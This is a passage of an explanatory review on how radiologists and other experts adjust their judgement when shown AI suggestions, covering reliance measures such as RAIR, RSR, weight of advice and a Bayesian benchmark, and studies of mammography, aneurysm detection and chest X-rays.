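# How experts adjust their judgement when they can see an AI's suggestions

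## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

In AI-advised decision-making, a model suggests an answer and a person sees it before giving the final one. Radiologists, physicians, historians and social scientists now do part of their work this way. Researchers call a person's reliance on the model appropriate when the person follows advice that is right, or that they could expect to be right, and otherwise keeps their own judgement. The same decision can be appropriate by one of these two standards and inappropriate by the other.

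*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve radiologists in Italy worked through 120 MRI scans of knees. For each scan, the radiologist decided whether it was abnormal and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then saw an AI system's diagnosis and could keep or change their answer. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw the advice. The researchers had simulated the AI and set it to be right 80% of the time, so a radiologist who always followed it would have gained about one percentage point. Any larger gain depended on which answers the radiologists changed.

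In interpretive work of this kind, the evidence supports more than one reading, and the expert often has context that the model lacks. A bright patch on a scan, for example, may be a tear or an artefact. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that a radiologist's judgement draws on the patient's history and laboratory results as well as the image. A model that processes only the image has no information about a fall the patient had last week. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the everyday example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but goes wrong on snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

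### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, though everyday speech and much research treat them as the same. Trust is a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Circumstances can prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice from someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

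Recent experiments show that trust differs from reliance, and that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people do with the advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people's trust ratings correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed the AI, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions, and the students learned the right answer after each conversation. They rated this assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed it 61% of the time on the fifth and last question, which was one they had felt least sure about.

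People can rely on a system too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost whatever benefit the controllers offered. Researchers who study AI advice call these errors overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement was or would have been right. Underreliance is rejecting, or giving too little weight to, advice that would have improved the judgement.

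### Counting the switches

To count either error, researchers need an answer key, an independent standard of the right answer. The expert's first judgement is then right or wrong, and so is the AI's advice, which makes four combinations. Where both are right, nobody can tell from the final answer whether the expert relied on the AI or on themselves. The same holds where both are wrong in the same way. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave these cases out and build one ratio on each of the remaining two combinations:

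- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the expert switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the expert was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the expert kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the expert was first right and the AI wrong.

Take an invented expert who answers 100 yes-or-no questions, first alone and then with the AI's answer in view.

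| First judgement and advice | Cases | What the expert does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 12, stays in 8 | 12 |
| Only the expert right | 10 | Stays in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |
| Neither right | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

RAIR is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and RSR is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The expert ends with 79 right answers. The expert alone would have had 70, the AI alone would have had 80, and an expert who switched in exactly the right cases would have had 90. The advice helped, but the pair still did one point worse than the AI alone, so it falls short of complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone. With the same RSR, the expert would have had to accept at least 14 of the 20 good corrections to reach complementarity.

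Final accuracy alone would not show any of this. A second expert might take the AI's answer almost every time, accepting 18 of the 20 good corrections and resisting only one of the 10 bad ones. This expert would also finish on 79, with a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 10%, but would need to check the AI's suggestions more carefully, whereas the first expert needs to listen to them more.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that used both photographs and specifications. When the display also showed the AI's separate judgements based on each source, the participants' score for appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, just short of statistical significance. The participants had not become better at telling good advice from bad, but they followed the AI more often, which was enough to raise the score because the AI was right in 75% of the cases.

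Schemmer and colleagues tested their own ratios on 200 lay participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews. The adviser was a simple text classifier, far weaker than a current language model, and the researchers chose reviews so that it was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. When the classifier highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to about 39% and RSR barely changed. This is the desired pattern, because deferring more to all advice would have lowered RSR. Even so, accuracy with and without advice did not differ significantly.

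*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the two ratios, while another ten used an older scheme that scores the final answer against the advice and ignores what the person thought first. The two methods give very different results for the 100 invented cases. The AI is wrong in 20 of them, and the expert ends up agreeing with it in 13 of those 20. These are the three bad switches and the 10 cases where both were wrong from the start. The older scheme therefore gives an overreliance rate of 65%. RSR counts only the 10 cases where the AI was wrong and the expert was right at first, and the AI misled the expert in 3 of those. Because the rate depends on which cases are in the denominator, comparisons of overreliance across studies need to account for that difference.

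For answers on a numerical scale researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A physician who first puts the chance of a disease at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25. A weight of zero means the advice changed nothing, one means the person fully adopted it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it records only whether the person switched. Campagner and colleagues point out that it also does not show whether the change improved the judgement.

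Two psychological tendencies are often used to explain what these measures pick up. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an initial answer, whether that is the AI's suggestion or one the expert has already written down. A count of errors is not enough to establish either one. For example, an expert who guessed right on weak evidence and then switched to the wrong answer of a usually accurate system has overrelied according to the answer key, but it is hard to call that a bias.

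### Outcome or expectation

Fok and Weld argue against scoring reliance by results. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Scored by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the cases apart beforehand. They propose calling reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever party, human or AI, they could expect to do better.

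Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, quantify that idea. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when the two disagree. The invented expert took the AI's answer in 15 of 30 disagreements (12 good switches and three bad ones), so the reliance level is 50%. Their benchmark is a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each party tends to be right in such circumstances, and picks the answer more likely to be right.

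The rational decision-maker's choice depends on how much the details of a case help them tell whether the AI is right. Suppose the details don't help at all, so every disagreement looks the same. The AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time, which gives a score of 80. A person who does this has an RSR of zero and has overrelied ten times if judged by outcomes, but has made no mistake if judged by expectation.

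If careful reading would expose all of the AI's errors, the rational score is 90, and the shortfall of the expert who scored 79 splits into two parts. Somebody who takes the AI's answer in only 15 disagreements, but picks 15 where the AI is right, gets 60 + 15 + 10 = 85. The five points between 90 and 85 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. The six points between 85 and 79 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a rational person could gain from having two opinions to choose between, here 90 − 80 = 10, which gives 0.5 and 0.6.

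Separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it changes what one would do about a bad result. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Advising participants to be more sceptical in general would have helped almost not at all, while helping them recognise the AI's weak spots might have helped a lot. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of both opinions would barely have beaten the AI alone, whatever the interface.

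Campagner and colleagues object that a reliance level captures the acceptance of good advice but leaves out the rejection of bad advice. That is a fair criticism of the level taken alone, though the discrimination loss largely accounts for the rejection of bad advice. Estimating what a rational person could have known seems a more serious practical difficulty, because when every case is a different text or image, there are no repeated cases from which to learn the odds. Guo and colleagues use an upper bound, which treats the observed results as if they had been knowable in advance, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases. Their rational decision-maker also has to choose one of two available answers, whereas an expert who disagrees with a model sometimes arrives at a third.

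The expectation standard looks clearly better for judging a single decision, because the person deciding doesn't yet know the correct answer. RAIR and RSR are still useful for describing a series of cases, as long as readers don't take an RSR below 100% as proof of carelessness.

### Measures of influence

Campagner and colleagues raise a different concern, that a clinician and an AI can agree most of the time even when the AI has no effect on the clinician's decisions. They applied a set of measures to four medical studies. By their count, the studies included 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the samples they describe add up to 314 people. In all four studies, the clinicians answered before they saw the AI's advice.

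Their influence index is the final answers' agreement with the AI minus the first answers' agreement with it, both corrected for chance agreement. Automation bias and "self-anchoring" are each measured with an odds ratio. The first compares how often clinicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept the right answer. The second compares how often they kept a wrong answer despite good advice with how often they accepted the correction. Values well above 1 suggest a problem. For the invented expert, the two ratios are about 0.41 and 0.64.

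| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Automation bias | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| ECG traces | 21 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Knee MRI | 12 | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |

The bottom two rows show why the index is useful. Agreement with the AI was nearly identical in the two studies, at 72% and 71%, but the advice had different effects. In the X-ray study, people changed their answers in response to the advice, and the odds of an error halved. In the knee study, the radiologists changed an answer to match the AI in only 3% of cases. They almost never followed bad advice, but they rejected good advice far more often than they accepted it. The X-ray figures come from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so the contrast is better as an illustration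 than as a finding about the two specialties.

The same group's measure of appropriate reliance is harder to interpret. It counts good switches and good refusals. It also counts cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, but only if the clinician's confidence then rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. A radiologist who is correct and already certain cannot become more certain, and so gets no credit for that case. This may partly explain why the knee study scores only 0.28. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), a related analysis of over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, reports appropriate reliance "well below 50%" and finds that participants neglected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The finding about neglected advice rests on simpler counts and deserves more weight than the overall figure.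 However, it comes entirely from studies in which clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may make them less likely to change their minds.

### What the measures need

These measures require a record of the expert's first judgement. Experimenters can ask for one, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. In ordinary work, the AI's suggestion is often on the screen when the expert opens the case, so there is no record of what they would have thought without it. Someone who saw only the final answers in the 100 invented cases would count 85 agreements with the AI but could not tell that 15 of them were changes of mind. Comparing experts who see the advice with others who do not gives its average effect on accuracy, but it does not identify the people who switched. Asking for a first answer may also change how experts behave, because it is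 a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice.

These experiments also seldom involve experts. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, often crowd workers on tasks outside their own field. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that the field has largely neglected realistic decisions. Researchers have occasionally computed RAIR and RSR for practising physicians, including dermatologists.

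The other requirement is an answer key, and this is the more serious problem for interpretive work. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from group psychology between "intellective" tasks, such as a mathematical puzzle, where one person can demonstrate the right answer to the others, and "judgmental" tasks, which have no demonstrably right answer. Reading a knee scan falls between the two, since surgery may eventually confirm the answer. A researcher deciding what an interview passage is about may never get such confirmation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance becomes harder to detect, and potentially more consequential, in areas without clear benchmarks. RAIR, RSR and discrimination loss cannot be calculated without an answer key. The weight of advice and the influence index still can, because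 they need only the first answer, the advice and the final answer, but they measure only how far a suggestion moved an expert, not whether the expert was right to move.

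## Radiologists shown wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists classify what they see on a mammogram using a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). A category is not a diagnosis, but it helps doctors decide what to do next (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Women in categories 1 (nothing to report) and 2 (benign finding) return to routine screening. Category 3 (probably benign) usually leads to another scan within months. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) normally lead to a biopsy, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 matters much more than one between 4 and 5.

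Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, used the scale to test how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms in a program that displayed a suggested category for each one. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

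The radiologists ranged from near-beginners to specialists. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives their average experience with mammograms.

| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
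| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, radiologists with five months of experience reading mammograms did about as well as those with a decade. They presumably couldn't have done so unaided, so relying on the suggestion probably helped them, but it hurt them when the suggestion was wrong. At these accuracy rates, an inexperienced reader would categorize about 25 of the 40 test mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one between 28 and 29. The fake AI got 28 right, so the inexperienced readers would have done better to copy every suggestion, and the very experienced readers scored barely higher than the AI alone.

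The researchers did not have the radiologists read any of the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation they acknowledged, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR for this experiment. The beginners' 80% error rate is not an overreliance rate, because some of them would have misjudged some of those mammograms anyway. The scoring was also strict. A radiologist who answered 5 when the correct answer was 4 was marked wrong, although the patient would have had a biopsy either way.

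### The first ten suggestions

Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the opening run of correct suggestions served to make the system credible. A radiologist using unfamiliar software has good reason to check each suggestion against the image. Each time they match, checking the next suggestion seems less worthwhile.

Some of this deference is rational. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success, for someone who starts with no opinion, as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). After ten correct suggestions out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92%, but the AI was right on 70% of the next 40 mammograms. The inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The AI was right 76% of the time over the whole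 session, so they had probably missed many of its errors. Anyone who held those two beliefs would have been right to defer, given what they could expect, but the beliefs were mistaken and the experimenters had encouraged them.

The radiologists also read faster as the session went on, which could mean they were checking less but could just as easily mean they were getting used to a new program. Dratsch and colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, worry that radiologists who have come to trust a system will "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them". Their experiment cannot show how much the early run of correct suggestions contributed, because no group of readers saw errors from the start.

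In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 student and qualified radiographers a real AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. Each person saw three of the 21 and never learned the right answers. Their stated trust in the AI fell over the study. People who haven't first seen an AI do well can apparently become wary of it within a few cases, although the AI's feedback didn't help when the AI was wrong.

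### False alarms and missed cancers

Radiologists with more than ten years of experience rejected a wrong suggested category 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. How much experience helps seems to depend on the direction of the error. Dratsch and colleagues computed a bias score for suggestions that were too suspicious. It averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for the most experienced.

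The figures for suggestions that were too low come from a weaker source, notes on the full paper that a reader, marick, posted online. According to the notes, six of the 12 wrong suggestions were too high and six too low, and the score adds up how many categories a radiologist moved towards the AI, to a maximum of 8. For suggestions that were too low, the averages were 6.3, 6.3 and 5.0. The other three averages in the notes match the published abstract, which is some reason to believe these. If they are right, the specialists mostly resisted suggestions that were too high but were swayed nearly as much as beginners by those that were too low, which can lead to a missed cancer.

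A study of brain scans found the same resistance to false alarms, using commercial software and mistakes it actually made. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 scans. Each read every scan once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans contained at least one false alarm. As in the mammogram study, the researchers first showed the radiologists a few cases, here five, in which the AI was right.

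Without the AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements that there was no aneurysm at the places the AI would wrongly mark. When they could see the AI's marks, they were certain in 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Among moderately experienced readers, the number of certain judgements fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance. The three very experienced readers were certain 19 times both with and without the AI.

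The inexperienced readers also gained the most. Their sensitivity, the share of real aneurysms they found, rose from 69% to 100%, and they read each scan about a minute faster. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readers this drop was not statistically significant. Some unnecessary MRIs may be an acceptable trade-off for a resident who would otherwise miss three in ten aneurysms.

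Radiologists may have recommended some of the extra follow-up without changing their minds, which would look like automation bias in a record of their recommendations. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on cancers that the AI misses. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. Median sensitivity on those 14 was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second when the AI had left a cancer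 unmarked.

The same readers did better on the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three prompts. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something there when reading alone, but only two did with the prompts in view. The prompts carried suspicion scores of 35% and 10%, and such low scores may have reassured the readers. Everyone also did the unaided round first, and a general tendency to mark fewer things the second time would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. A drop of 32 points in sensitivity is large for that explanation alone, but some of it may be unrelated to the AI.

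### From the category to the biopsy

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how AI suggestions affect the choice of BI-RADS category and the choice of what to do next. Each category points to a next step, so a radiologist who resists a wrong suggestion about the category should also choose the right plan. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented cases, each a written description of the patient and the imaging findings with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and set the right answers. For every case, half the residents saw a sensible estimate and half saw a badly wrong one. They then chose a category and a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

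Residents in their first three years chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases when shown a sensible estimate and 45.3% when shown a wrong one. On the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right in 90.7% of cases with a sensible estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

These advanced residents kept to their own judgement even when the estimate for a malignant case was falsely low, unlike the far more experienced screening readers, who overlooked cancers that the AI had left unmarked. The format may explain the difference. The written cases described the lesion, so a low risk estimate could not cause anyone to overlook it, whereas the reader of a real mammogram has to find the cancer first. Experience may help more with weighing a known finding than with searching an image that the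 AI has left unmarked, though no study here compared the two directly.

When the AI's estimate was wrong, 19.4% of the evaluations with the right category (about 18 of 93) still came with a plan that followed the AI. For example, a resident could classify a lesion as suspicious but, reassured by the AI's low estimate, not send the patient for a biopsy. The figure for the opposite pattern, a wrong category with the right plan, was only 4.3%. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees classify lesions independently but defer to the AI when deciding what to do.

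The study's totals do not support that contrast. When shown wrong estimates, residents chose the right category in 93 of 150 evaluations and the right plan in 101. If 18 of the 93 had a wrong plan, then 75 had both right, and the other 26 right plans came with a wrong category, so the opposite pattern was more common. Some residents did follow the AI after classifying correctly, but the study is poor evidence that the AI sways plans more easily than categories. Residents also chose the wrong plan in 16% of evaluations when the estimate was sensible, so a few of the 18 plans might have been wrong anyway.

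### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

If inexperience makes people vulnerable, teaching them about AI might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each one. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

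About 70% of the participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing the physician's group. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole unadjusted gap in reasoning scores, the gap on them averaged about 23 points.

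Sánchez points out that all 44 physicians had taken the course. Training therefore did not prevent the problem, but the trial could not measure whether it reduced the problem. The trial also had no group working without a chatbot. On the three altered cases, one group had bad advice and the other had good advice, so the gap between their scores combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Physicians working alone might have scored somewhere in between. The comparison between right and wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment has the same limitation.

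### Planted errors and real screening

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. That seems right, but the effect in practice isn't necessarily smaller. Frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, as the radiographers with the poor AI did. A radiologist whose software has been right for months may check it less than one who has used it for ten mammograms. But a radiologist responsible for a patient may also look more carefully than a volunteer. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

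The mammogram study also cannot show that people defer to advice because it comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Residents change their minds much less often when they use real software and can see their own first answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents in Romania judged 223 breasts alone and then again with a commercial AI. They changed the category in 9.7% of readings. With the AI, they identified 82.3% of the cases that two expert radiologists considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. Wrong suggestions are not the only problem, because some radiologists give AI too little weight, as those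 in the knee study did and as work on chest X-rays also suggests.

The largest test of AI in actual screening is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with a 44% lower reading workload.

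The final analysis, which *The Lancet* published in 2026, counted interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, to check whether AI-supported reading left more cancers unnoticed even though it found more at screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

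These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong suggestions, because a screening trial averages over all cases, including the many where the AI is right. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and the AI misses ten of the cancers. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, radiologists would find about seven of those ten without the AI and about four with it. If the AI's marks helped them find four more of the other 90, they would still find about one more in total. The loss was so visible in the eye-tracking study because the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

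Other differences probably help as well. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check because the radiologist only has to look at the spot, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. No trial has tested this idea, and it doesn't apply to cancers the AI fails to mark. MASAI changed the whole reading procedure, so its results don't measure how a suggestion affects an individual radiologist.

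Even with AI support, about one cancer in five in MASAI was found only between screening rounds. A radiologist reading without the AI might have caught some of these, but the trial's totals do not show how many. These cancers appear months or years after the radiologist's decision, and physicians do not always change how much they rely on an AI even when they see the outcome.

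## Radiologists who give too little weight to AI readings of chest X-rays

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be pus, blood or some other fluid, and radiologists often can't tell which from the image alone. Pneumonia is the likely explanation if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if not. A radiologist who has the image, the patient's history and the AI's result has more information than an AI that processes only the image, and should diagnose more accurately with the AI's result than without it.

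In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first circulated in 2023, latest revision August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI's readings of chest X-rays. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. Each radiologist read the X-rays of 50 or 60 past patients from Stanford's hospitals, gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and also gives a probability for each finding.

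Radiologists in the experiment saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York. The specialists read every case with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%.

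On the two broad findings that the researchers had chosen in advance, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the answer key. Seeing the patient's history, however, reduced the average gap from the answer key by 4%. Some of this small gain may arise because the specialists who set the key had also seen the history.

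The radiologists had little reason to dismiss the AI. They had read how its performance compared with that of other radiologists and looked at its output on 50 example patients, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate. The AI did affect their judgement. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The losses need an explanation because an ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having more information.

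### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule states how a rational person should revise a probability as evidence comes in. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence becomes a number to add or subtract. Log odds of zero mean 50%, and negative log odds mean less than 50%. For a radiologist with an AI, the rule is:

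Posterior log odds = prior log odds + evidence in the radiologist's own reading + evidence the AI adds, given that reading

The evidence an observation provides for a finding is the logarithm of the observation's probability if the finding is present divided by its probability if the finding is absent. How much evidence the AI's result adds depends on the radiologist's own reading, because both look at the same image. If both react to the same shadow, the AI's result adds less information than it seems to.

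Suppose a patient comes from a group in which 20% have the finding, so the prior log odds are −1.39. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the finding as in people without it. That adds 1.39, which brings the log odds to zero and the radiologist's probability to 50%. Assume for simplicity that the AI has used everything the radiologist saw in the image and more, so the radiologist should adopt the AI's probability. If that probability is 10%, or log odds of −2.20, the AI's extra information should add −2.20 to the radiologist's log odds.

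Agarwal and colleagues compared real radiologists with this benchmark by estimating two weights:

Reported log odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1). The estimates for the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI were different. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own reading nearly all of it. The researchers call this automation neglect, a form of underreliance.

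For the invented patient, a weight of 0.26 turns the AI's −2.20 into −0.57, so the radiologist ends at 36% instead of 10%. The radiologists' follow-up decisions implied that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one third. At 36% the radiologist still orders follow-up, which they would not do at 10%. But 36% is closer to the right answer than the 50% they started from. If a radiologist's only mistake is giving the AI too little weight, the advice moves them in the right direction but not far enough, so it does no harm.

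The other error, treating the two readings as independent, is the one that causes harm. Suppose the AI gives 40% for the same patient. Its estimate is based on the same shadow and is slightly lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist should go down from 50% to 40%. A radiologist who forgets that both readings are based on the same shadow compares the AI's 40% with the 20% for patients in general and treats it as fresh evidence for the finding. Adding that evidence (0.98 in log-odds) at full weight raises the radiologist's estimate to 73%.

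| AI's probability | Right answer | Too little weight only | Treated as independent only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 31% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 56% |

With both errors, a radiologist at 50% who sees the AI's 40% moves up to 56%. The weight of advice is then −0.6, which looks like a rejection of the AI, though the radiologist may well believe they took its reading into account. In the experiment, radiologists' probabilities likewise rose on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although under the benchmark they should have fallen.

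The researchers also sorted the judgements by the predicted effect of neglecting the overlap. In about 25% of cases, radiologists who neglected it were still predicted to do better with the AI, and the AI reduced the gap between their judgement and the answer key by 0.095. In about 22%, they were predicted to move the wrong way, and the gap grew by 0.042. In the remaining half, they were predicted to move the right way but might go too far, and the gap grew by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost zero. A perfect reasoner would have reduced the gap by about 0.08, roughly a third of its average size of 0.22.

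The explanation is persuasive but not conclusive. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and their fitted model correctly predicts the directions of the effects but greatly underestimates the benefit in the first group. They also leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand how the AI's predictions relate to their own. If a radiologist believed that the software detects patterns people cannot see, it would be reasonable to treat its result as separate evidence.

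### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining their own readings with the AI's, a hospital might do better not to have them combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases when checking for airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), based only on the AI's predicted probability. Each case could go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They counted a radiologist's time as $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of a missed finding.

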